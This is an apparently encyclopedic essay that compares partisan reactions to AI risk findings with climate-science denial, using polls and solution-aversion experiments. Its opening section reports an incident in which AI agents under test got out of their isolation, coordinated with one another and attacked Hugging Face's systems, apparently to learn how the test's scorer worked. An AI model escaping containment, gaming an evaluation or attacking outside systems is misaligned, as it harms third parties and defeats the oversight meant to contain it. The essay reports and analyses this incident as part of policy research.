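# Partisan rejection of AI risk evidence and attitudes toward regulation

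## The question and what would answer it

Partisan rejection of AI risk evidence is the tendency, so far as it exists, for supporters of one political party to dismiss reports of harm from artificial intelligence more readily than supporters of the other. The idea comes from older American disputes in which Republicans have doubted climate science and some public-health findings more than Democrats have. Researchers have traced part of that doubt to dislike of the regulation those findings were used to justify. AI may or may not follow this pattern, and there may be less to explain than the comparison suggests, since surveys from 2025 and 2026 show small gaps between the parties on AI risk and larger ones on policy.

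### One incident and the rules attached to it

Suppose a reader learns from an article that AI agents under test broke into an outside company's systems in July 2026, and the article says this shows a need for federal rules. The break-in did happen, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction) could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI confirmed the intrusion in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and called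 it a "warning shot".

On July 23 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited the break-in as a sign that the danger is "no longer theoretical". But Virtualization Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) pointed out that the posted draft is dated July 13. That is three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight before OpenAI admitted its part. Lieu and Moran drafted the bill first and cited the break-in in support of it afterwards. There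 is nothing improper in that, and it shows that support for regulation can be separate from the evidence cited for it.

Some people accept both. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who opened an investigation into the break-in, wants AI developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that this position was summarized at a September 30 hearing as "If you break it, you pay for it." *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) noted that it puts Hawley at odds with much of the Republican party and with the White House.

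Others accept the finding but resist the proposed rules. Clément Delangue runs the company that the agents attacked, so he has little reason to doubt that the attack happened. When an interviewer asked about the kill switch bill in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), Delangue did not endorse it. He argued instead for mandatory disclosure of such attacks and for more open models, which anyone can download and use in self-defence. "Conceding that the incident happened is not the same as conceding the frame", wrote the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. Klonick argues that OpenAI lowered its own safeguards and built its containment badly, and that incident reporting, independent audits and liability rules would address this problem, while a kill switch would not.

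Some people also reject the finding. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses a fiancé at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, collected hostile replies from the social network Bluesky. One user called the story "basically a marketing pitch". Another reply was that the agents had no intentions of their own, and a third was that they were only acting out hacker stories from their training data. These last two dispute what the break-in means, not whether it happened. The column doesn't give the party affiliation of any of these people, and none of the replies it quotes mentions regulation.

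An AI risk finding is a reported result or incident that bears on harm from AI, such as the break-in. Rejecting evidence means judging a finding false, exaggerated or not credible. Opposing a policy based on the finding is a separate act. Someone who thinks OpenAI exaggerated the story for investors, for example, may want to regulate OpenAI even more. Polling people only about regulation therefore cannot measure whether they believe the finding.

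### What the parties usually think of regulation

In the United States, Democrats tend to see government regulation of business as necessary to protect the public, while Republicans tend to see it as a burden that does more harm than good. In a survey from around 2015 by the Public Affairs Council, an association for corporate lobbying and communications staff, 65% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans called regulation of business necessary to protect the public interest. The difference between the two parties, or partisan gap, was 37 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Views of government and the nation* describes the same division as continuing. Researchers often look beyond party affiliation to individualism, which in surveys of cultural values is the belief that people should secure their own welfare without government interference.

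Americans agree less about what each party's politicians want than this might suggest. In YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), half of Americans said that most Democratic politicians want to increase government regulation, and 45% said that most Republican politicians want to decrease it, but 28% said that most Republican politicians want to increase it.

Attitudes to federal power also depend on which party holds the White House. During the Obama and Biden administrations, between 74% and 82% of Republicans told Gallup that the federal government had too much power. The share of Democrats who said so was 36% in Obama's last year and 44% to 50% in Donald Trump's first term. This makes attitudes to AI regulation harder to predict, because in 2026 a new federal power over AI companies would go first to a Republican administration. That administration has generally preferred voluntary commitments,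 but in June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, as Klonick recounts. Republicans in Congress have also discussed the break-in. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, cited it as a reason to give more resources to the federal office that works on AI standards, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. The senators whom Liu quotes from the September hearing argued about China and about rules, but none of them disputed that the agents had broken in.

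### Findings and forecasts

METR's investigators studied the break-in using more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. They acknowledged that a small part of the activity was missing from the data, that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. Some details remain open to argument, including the agents' motive, but a reader can doubt the explanations of the motive and still accept that the break-in happened. OpenAI names the agents' search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

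Predictions that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity have no such record to support them. Researchers often state them as a "p(doom)", a personal probability of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard method for estimating this probability. The estimates rest on theoretical argument and expert judgement about events that have never occurred, and they vary widely among established computer scientists. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for Roman Yampolskiy.

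Less famous experts also disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These views are compatible, and at least about a fifth of the sample must have held both, since the figures add up to 120%. Answers also differed by occupation. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57.

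Field's sample is small, and only about one in ten people who received the survey replied. The survey is also old for this subject. In early 2025, 42% of respondents thought AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. In September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

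Climate scientists, by contrast, agree almost unanimously that human activity is warming the planet, because they can measure the warming and test explanations of it against long records. Someone who denies it disagrees with nearly the whole field, whereas someone who denies that AI will cause a catastrophe disagrees with Hinton but agrees with LeCun. The comparison is imperfect because it sets an observed trend beside a prediction. Measured warming is more like an incident such as the break-in, and AI catastrophe is more like the collapse of civilisation through climate change, on which climate scientists agree far less.

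Even Yampolskiy, who is among the writers most alarmed about AI risk, draws roughly the same line. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy calls it denialism to dismiss risks from existing systems, but accepts "skepticism" as a fair name for doubt about future superintelligent ones, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test them. Yampolskiy doesn't keep to this distinction throughout the paper, and elsewhere defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. That consensus is largely the AI safety community's, and most of its members joined because they already took the risk seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders are in denial.

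*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in 2025) examines what informed people disagree about when they discuss AI. The study used several language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme with many guests from technology. The models broke down what the guests said about AI into conclusions and the premises beneath them. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. The models then formed over 9,000 pairs, each matching an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one about human extinction or similar outcomes, and looked for where the two sides disagreed.

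Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, meaning those that do not depend on some other disagreement. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.7% of the root disagreements, and causal beliefs made up 28.6% of the premises but 40.1% of the root disagreements. For instance, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and failures that allow no second chance.

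This is useful evidence that people can doubt catastrophe without rejecting any findings. It is weaker evidence about partisans, because podcast guests are not the voting public and the study does not sort them by party. Koçak and colleagues also analyse only the reasons guests state, and expressly make no claim about why guests argue as they do. A guest who disliked regulation and lowered every forecast as a result would appear in the results as someone with a different forecast. Motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one, can probably distort forecasts more than beliefs about incidents, because there is less evidence to constrain forecasts. A partisan gap on the probability of catastrophe would therefore deserve an explanation, but it would not show that either party was rejecting evidence.

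### The candidate causes

If Republicans do turn out to reject AI risk findings more than Democrats, there could be several causes. The climate comparison suggests dislike of regulation. People may doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the solution attached to it, an effect called solution aversion that experimenters have reported for climate change. They may also reject findings because they lack education or technical knowledge (the knowledge-deficit explanation), or because they form their views from signals of where their party or its leader stands (party cues). Companies or think tanks may organise campaigns to spread doubt. Readers may distrust whoever reports the finding. Or they may believe it and care more about something else, such as staying ahead of China. Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa, made that argument at the September hearing ("If we pause, we're not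 going to see China pause"), and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, raised a similar concern.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when the finding stays the same and something around it changes.

| Candidate cause | A different policy accompanies the finding | The reader has more education or technical knowledge | A different speaker presents the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
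| Dislike of regulation | Republicans believe the finding more when the remedy is voluntary or market-based | Little change, or a wider gap if knowledge supplies better counter-arguments | Little change while the remedy stays the same |
| Lack of knowledge | No change | Belief rises in both parties and the gap narrows | Little change, unless the speaker explains better |
| Party cues | Little change, unless the policy itself signals a party | No narrowing; attentive partisans may follow the cue more closely | Belief moves towards the position of the reader's own party leader |
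| Organised campaigns | Doubt grows where a campaign is fighting the policy | Depends on who sees the campaign's messages | Belief falls after a campaign's messages, most of all when their source is hidden |
| Distrust of the messenger | Little change | Little change, unless education affects trust | Belief rises when a source the reader trusts reports the finding |
| Competing priorities | Support for action changes, belief in the finding does not | Little change | Little change in belief |

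The most direct test is an experiment in which researchers give randomly chosen groups the same account of the break-in. For one group the account comes with a proposal for federal rules, for another with a proposal for a voluntary industry standard, and for a third with no remedy. Researchers then ask everyone whether the account is true before asking what the government should do. The first and third groups differ only in regulatory framing, which means presenting a finding together with the claim that it calls for government rules. If Republicans in the first group doubt the break-in more than Republicans in the third, and Democrats show no such difference, the framing caused the added doubt.

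It would still be unclear why, because a call for federal rules sounds like a Democratic proposal, and a Republican who doubts the finding may be reacting to the party rather than the rules. The AI Kill Switch Act has a Democratic sponsor, Lieu, and a Republican one, Moran, so an experimenter could truthfully present the same bill as Lieu's to some readers and as Moran's to others. If Republican readers doubt the break-in when the bill is presented as Lieu's but accept it when the bill is presented as Moran's, dislike of the rules cannot explain the difference, because the rules are identical. If they doubt it equally in both cases, and more than when no bill is mentioned, dislike of the rules is the better explanation.

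Distrust and party cues also overlap, since both predict that people's reactions will depend on who presents the evidence. Comparing METR with OpenAI as the source would help to separate them, because neither speaks for a party and only OpenAI has a product to sell. Campaigns are harder to test this way because they take months and may work through any of the other causes, for example by recruiting a party leader or persuading people that scientists want to take over the economy. Evidence about campaigns has to come from records of who spent money on which messages, and from whether belief fell among the people who saw them.

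## How far Republicans and Democrats differ on AI risk

Opinion on climate change is an example of a large partisan gap. In a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026). The gap was 54 points, and it has been at least 46 points in every such survey since 2016. Gallup found a wider gap in the same month, with 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans attributing the warming to human activity, as Branch (2026) reports in *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*. Part of the difference between the two polls probably comes from their answer options. Gallup asked people to choose between human and natural causes, while Pew also let them say that there is no solid evidence of warming or that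 they were not sure.

The parties are just as far apart on what to do about climate change. In the same Pew survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal action on climate, a gap of 56 points. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that this gap has not fallen below 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked the question. The parties differ far less on AI, with gaps well below 50 points both on whether it is dangerous and on whether to regulate it.

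### Belief that AI is dangerous

In August 2023 Republicans were, if anything, slightly more worried about AI than Democrats. YouGov found that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). By April 2025 Democrats were slightly more worried. In a nationally representative poll that month by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI will threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). The parties also barely differed on the benefits. In each party 29% expected AI to make them more productive, and about a fifth thought it would make people less lonely.

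Pew Research Center's surveys show the same change over a longer period. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2025 it surveyed 5,023 adults and found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). Until then Republicans had been the more concerned party. Their figure fell by 9 points after 2023, while the Democrats' figure rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

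This question measures mood, and a person can be concerned about AI in daily life without thinking about extinction. Still, the history matters for the causes set out earlier. Republicans already disliked regulation in 2023, when they were the more worried party, so that dislike alone cannot explain why their concern has fallen since. Perhaps they came to associate AI risk with regulation only later, or perhaps they followed the lead of a new president.

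ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The figures come from a poll of 2,545 adults conducted October 9–13, 2026 (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026). The 16-point gap is more than twice the one in the UMass poll.

Answers to the three extinction questions should not be read as a trend, because each question set a higher bar than the one before. Agreement fell from 78% in 2023 to 53% in 2025 and 24% in 2026 among Republicans, and from 75% to 60% to 40% among Democrats. But the pollsters first asked whether AI *could someday* pose a threat, then whether it *will* threaten humanity, and then whether the risk of extinction is *high*. Someone who thinks the risk is moderate would say yes to the first and no to the last. In a September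 2026 Politico poll that Goddard (2026) summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A month later, only 33% of Americans told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high. Wording can also change the partisan gap, because the parties can't differ much on a statement that nearly everyone agrees with. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of this research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask.

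The gap between the parties also varies across polls about the speed of AI development. In a poll that ran from May 29 to June 1, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI was developing too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said yes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The gap was 5 points in the first poll and more than 20 in the second, although the questions were almost the same and the polls were taken within four months of each other.

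Opinion may have moved over the summer, or the two organisations may have reached different kinds of people. Asking the same people twice gives better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative, and asked 93% of them again in June and July. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact in the earlier survey, compared with 41% and 36% in the later one. The gap was therefore not growing before the middle of July. If it did grow afterwards, Donald Trump's dismissal of warnings about AI as a "hoax" is one possible reason, but the autumn polls used different questions and cannot confirm it.

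These questions were all about forecasts or general impressions rather than whether a reported incident happened, so none strictly measures rejection of an AI risk finding. The closest was a question in the October poll about AI hacking secure computer systems, which OpenAI's agents had done three months earlier. Majorities of both parties, and 73% of Americans overall, called this a high risk. That result would be unlikely if most Republicans disbelieved reports of AI break-ins.

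### Support for regulation

The gap is usually wider on policy, but it depends heavily on what the pollster asks. Eichen and colleagues expected a clear division because the parties differ so much on regulating business in general, but majorities of both parties agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI (66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). That 12-point gap is larger than the 7-point gap on the threat to humanity. After the researchers controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age, party had no significant effect.

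That last result holds ideology constant, which removes much of what makes the parties different, since most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats. A Republican and a Democrat who are equally conservative tend to agree about regulating AI, but Republicans and Democrats overall still differ by 12 points. The result also doesn't show that dislike of regulation has no influence, because much of that dislike would show up in ideology.

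On some questions, the parties hardly differ. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI rules should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation, and 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for an advocacy group, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that developers should have to meet national safety standards before releasing a new model.

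On other questions, the parties differ by more than 20 points. In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). By the summer, the figures were 80% and 58%. In an October ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough, according to the full report republished by The Pulse of NH. In Georgia that month, 82% of Democratic and 61% of Republican likely voters wanted the government to do more rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

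Fox News and Demand Progress asked about regulation in principle, while Annenberg and ABC asked people to judge what the government had done so far, which in 2026 meant the Trump administration. A Republican who wants safety standards may still be reluctant to say that a Republican administration has fallen short. Annenberg's summer survey fits this reading. Few Republicans (9%) or Democrats (8%) thought the government had done too much to regulate AI, but 31% of Republicans said it had done "about the right amount", compared with 12% of Democrats. Trust has shifted in the same direction. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026 the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans.

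The federal government has few binding rules for AI, so a Republican who calls that "about the right amount" may simply prefer few rules. Demand Progress's poll gives some reason to doubt that this preference fully explains the answer. It included two consecutive questions, one about AI and one about business in general, on whether respondents worried more that the government would regulate too much or not enough. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans said not enough, a gap of 9 points. On business in general, 65% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said not enough, a gap of 40 points. At least in that poll, many Republicans who dislike regulation made an exception for AI.

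I would not rely on the exact numbers. Demand Progress was campaigning on the issue, and the poll first asked people whether they trusted AI companies and whether large technology companies had too much influence, which may have made some Republicans more supportive of regulation. But the difference between a 9-point gap and a 40-point gap is too large for question order alone to explain.

The gap also grows when a question mentions politicians. Demand Progress asked whether states should be free to make their own AI laws, and 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said yes. It later told respondents that Republicans wanted to put a ban on such laws into the annual defence bill and that Democrats opposed this. This time, 65% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans sided with keeping the ban out. The second question also introduced the defence bill, so the party labels may not account for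 the whole increase in the gap from 10 points to 33. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and the parties were 65 points apart. That was the narrowest gap among the eight policy areas in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

### Two polls that asked about both

Annenberg's summer survey and the October ABC poll each included both belief and policy questions, so answers to the two can be compared within the same sample. If the questions came from separate polls, a difference in the answers could be due to other differences between the polls.

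| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's overall impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| | Negative for privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| | Negative for children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| | Negative for the accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| | Negative for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
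| | Negative for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| | High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |

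In Annenberg's survey, the gap between the parties widens from 5 points on general belief to 22 on policy. With 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the sample, the sampling error on a difference between the parties is roughly 7 points either way, so chance could explain the 5-point gap but not the 22-point one. The earlier survey found similar gaps of 7 and 24 points, but most of the respondents were the same people, so it adds less confirmation than a separate sample would.

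A rough check with Annenberg's February–March figures indicates that most of the partisan disagreement on policy comes from something other than beliefs about AI's overall impact. Among people who expected that impact to be very negative, 83% thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive, a difference of 40 points. Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative impact. If 7% of Republicans moved from the most optimistic answer to the most pessimistic, Republican support for more regulation would rise by about 3 points, but the gap between the parties was 24 points.

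This differs from climate change, where the partisan gap on the cause of warming (54 points) is almost as wide as the gap on government action (56). If Republicans were denying that AI is dangerous to protect their view of regulation, the gap in belief should be about as wide as the gap in support for regulation. On the general question, the gap in belief is narrower. This comparison is crude, though, because a single question about "impact" covers everything from medical research to extinction, and a few people might want regulation only because of one specific danger.

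The subject of a harm seems to predict the size of the partisan gap at least as well as how close the question is to policy. The widest gap in the ABC poll is on a risk, economic inequality, and in Annenberg's survey the gap on environmental harm is as wide as the one on regulation. Democrats and Republicans argued about both subjects long before AI. Someone who thinks that complaints about inequality are overblown, or that environmentalists exaggerate, can apply that view to AI without having any particular opinion of the technology. Privacy and children's safety have no such history of party conflict, and the gap there is 9 points.

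This explanation doesn't account for the 16-point gap on the extinction question, since neither party had an established position on extinction by AI. That gap is the best evidence in these polls that partisanship is affecting belief in AI risk itself. But it comes from one question in one poll, and most people in both parties did not call the risk high.

### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

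One large study reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about polarisation than most of the polls. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez, in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom AI will help and hurt. They asked, for example, whether AI will lower prices or harm consumers, and whether it will complement workers' skills or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers rather than by age, income or party. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes four groups. People at one end expect AI to assist workers and benefit consumers, while people at the other expect companies to use it to cut staff.

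People who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on business, while more optimistic people prefer retraining and other policies that help workers adapt. Borwein and colleagues report that these beliefs already divide voters along party lines and conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

That seems to contradict Eichen and colleagues, who describe Democrats and Republicans as agreeing. I think the difference in subject explains most of the conflict. Borwein and colleagues asked about the economy, where polls also find wide gaps. Besides the 30-point gap on inequality, Annenberg found gaps of 16 points on jobs and, in its earlier survey, 15 on the economy as a whole. Among employed people, half of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. None of these questions concerned AI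 escaping human control. The AP-NORC poll found that most people in both parties want the government to make preventing that a priority.

Polls and latent class analysis also measure different things. A poll can find the same percentage of worried people in each party even when their reasons differ, and latent class analysis would detect that difference. But with 6,056 respondents, researchers can detect a link between belief and party that is too weak to matter much in practice, so the finding that beliefs align with party does not by itself show how wide the division is.

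The survey also cannot show whether people's views on regulation or their expectations about AI came first. People may support restrictions because they expect AI to destroy jobs, or they may dislike restrictions on business and therefore find it easier to believe that AI will help workers. The second explanation, solution aversion, would produce the same pattern of answers as the first, and party loyalty could too.

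The dispute over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, shows how quickly opinion on policy can change while expectations about AI barely move. Trump strongly supports building data centres, but the share of Republicans who opposed a new one in their area rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026. Over the same period, the share of Republicans who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 38% to 36%. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats were opposed in August. Asked why, opponents most often cited environmental damage, followed by noise and other nuisances for people living nearby. Only 13% of respondents mentioned distrust of AI or the companies that make it.

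## Climate science: disbelief that depends on the proposed solution

Solution aversion would explain why the partisan gap on the cause of global warming is about as wide as the gap on climate policy. Emission limits, carbon taxes and international agreements all give governments more power over business, so someone who dislikes that power has a reason to hope the warming is exaggerated. Campbell and Kay (2014) named the effect in *Solution Aversion* and tested it in four studies.

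Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014) described the term as a new name for an old phenomenon in climate politics. Campbell and Kay added an attempt to separate dislike of the remedy from people's feelings about the problem. IFLScience quoted Campbell as saying, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". If that is right, Republicans should find the same climate evidence more believable when it comes with a remedy they like, and Democrats should become sceptical when a problem seems to call for a remedy they dislike. Neither effect would be expected from a general Republican distrust of science.

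### Free-market belief and climate doubt

In a survey of more than 1,000 visitors to climate blogs, published in 2013, Stephan Lewandowsky, Klaus Oberauer and Gilles Gignac found that the more strongly people endorsed unregulated markets, the more likely they were to reject climate science. Blog visitors care about the subject far more than most people do, so the link is probably weaker in the general public. But Matthew Hornsey and colleagues also found a link between politics and climate beliefs in a 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. Values, ideology and political affiliation predicted belief in climate change better than education or sex did.

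These correlations fit solution aversion, but also other explanations. Lewandowsky and colleagues found that supporters of free markets were also more likely to deny that smoking causes lung cancer and that HIV causes AIDS. Solution aversion easily explains the denial about smoking, because governments tax and restrict tobacco, but it explains the denial about HIV less well, because accepting that a virus causes AIDS implies little regulation of business. Some of the link between free-market belief and climate doubt may therefore come from a wider suspicion of official science.

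Surveys also do not show whether people's beliefs about climate change shape their views of climate policy or the reverse. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked Americans about their belief in climate change and their support for either cap-and-trade, under which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit, or a carbon tax that would not raise the government's total revenue. People who believed more strongly in climate change supported the policies more. Belief accounted for about 40% of the variation in support among the 433 Republicans and 15% among the 458 Democrats. Van Boven and colleagues point out that opposition to the policy could be causing the doubt.

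People who believe in free markets may also dislike a climate policy that relies on a market. Economists usually call cap-and-trade a market-based policy, because companies decide among themselves who cuts emissions. In *The ‘climatism’ cartel*, Bohr argues that climate change deniers with strong free-market views oppose it because they see a carbon market as unnatural. In their view, a real market should need no government to create it, whereas a carbon market exists only where a government has made emission permits scarce. An experimenter who assumed conservatives would like cap-and-trade could therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that solution aversion does not exist.

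### Campbell and Kay's four studies

Campbell and Kay ran a correlational study and then three experiments, each with between 120 and 188 participants. In the correlational study, dislike of the usual remedies explained more of Republicans' doubt than fear of climate change itself did. This result has the same weakness as the other surveys, because people who already doubt the science will naturally see the remedies as a waste. The experiments were meant to address this problem.

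According to Duke Today (2014), the news service of the researchers' university, Republicans and Democrats in the central experiment read a statement that global temperatures will rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a carbon tax or another form of government regulation as a response to the warming, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for instance through innovative green technology. The researchers then asked participants how much warming they themselves expected.

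When the policy was regulation, 22% of Republicans expected at least as much warming as the statement predicted, compared with 55% when the policy was free-market technology, although the statement about temperature was the same in both cases. Democrats' answers did not differ between the two policies, as solution aversion predicts if few Democrats object to either a carbon tax or green technology.

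Another experiment replaced climate change with air pollution that damages the lungs, and it also found that people were more sceptical about the problem when the remedy conflicted with their values. Air pollution has been a much less partisan subject than climate change, which suggests that the effect doesn't come only from the long argument over climate.

The last experiment reversed the political sides. Participants read about violent home break-ins and a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. People who favoured gun control gave lower estimates of how common such break-ins are when the proposal was to loosen the laws. Someone who wants fewer guns in private hands has a reason to hope that few people need one for protection. The result suggests that liberals too can play down a problem when they dislike the proposed solution, so the partisan gap on climate change may come from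 the remedies under discussion rather than from a difference in how liberals and conservatives think.

Participants in the climate experiment judged a forecast rather than a measurement, which limits what the experiment can show about rejection of evidence. The experiment also compared only two remedies. The 33-point gap between them could mean that regulation made Republicans more doubtful, that green technology made them less doubtful, or both. Separating these effects would require another group that read the statement with no remedy.

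### Geoengineering in place of emission limits

A larger experiment, reported in Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues' *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, did include such a group. The alternative remedy was geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the Earth's environment to offset some effects of greenhouse gases. Proposals include machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and particles or clouds that reflect sunlight. The researchers recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England.

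Kahan and colleagues expected people to react according to their cultural values, which they measured on two scales. "Hierarchical individualists" respect established authority and want little interference in business. "Egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective responsibility. According to the theory behind the study, cultural cognition, people credit or dismiss evidence of a danger in ways that fit their group's picture of a good society. This theory overlaps with solution aversion. But in Campbell and Kay's account, a conservative resists climate science because its remedy would be unwelcome, while in Kahan and colleagues' account, the reason is that accepting the science would mean siding against friends, relatives and coworkers.

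Each participant first read one of three news stories. In the first, a fictional academy of scientists called for a stricter ceiling on carbon dioxide than the United Nations had approved. In the second, the same academy called for investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. The third, unrelated to the climate, was about a town making property developers pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, which the researchers had assembled from real papers. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so the planned limits would not prevent flooded coasts and severe droughts. Participants rated how convincing it was, whether its computer models were reliable and whether its authors were biased.

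The two cultural groups disagreed less about the article after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. Hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 points higher with geoengineering, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 points lower, on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation. Half or more of the change therefore came from egalitarian communitarians rating the article lower, so it is wrong to describe the result as conservatives coming to accept the science. This fits the theory that both groups judge evidence by what it seems to stand for, but it would disappoint anyone hoping to use geoengineering to persuade people.

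Readers disagreed about the article roughly as much after the geoengineering story as after the traffic-light story, which had no climate content. In the American sample, they disagreed more after the story about emission limits. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a call for regulation divides people than that an attractive technology unites them. Kahan and colleagues reply, fairly, that nobody outside a laboratory hears climate science with no remedy attached. Still, the result supports reporting a finding without a remedy as much as it supports changing the remedy.

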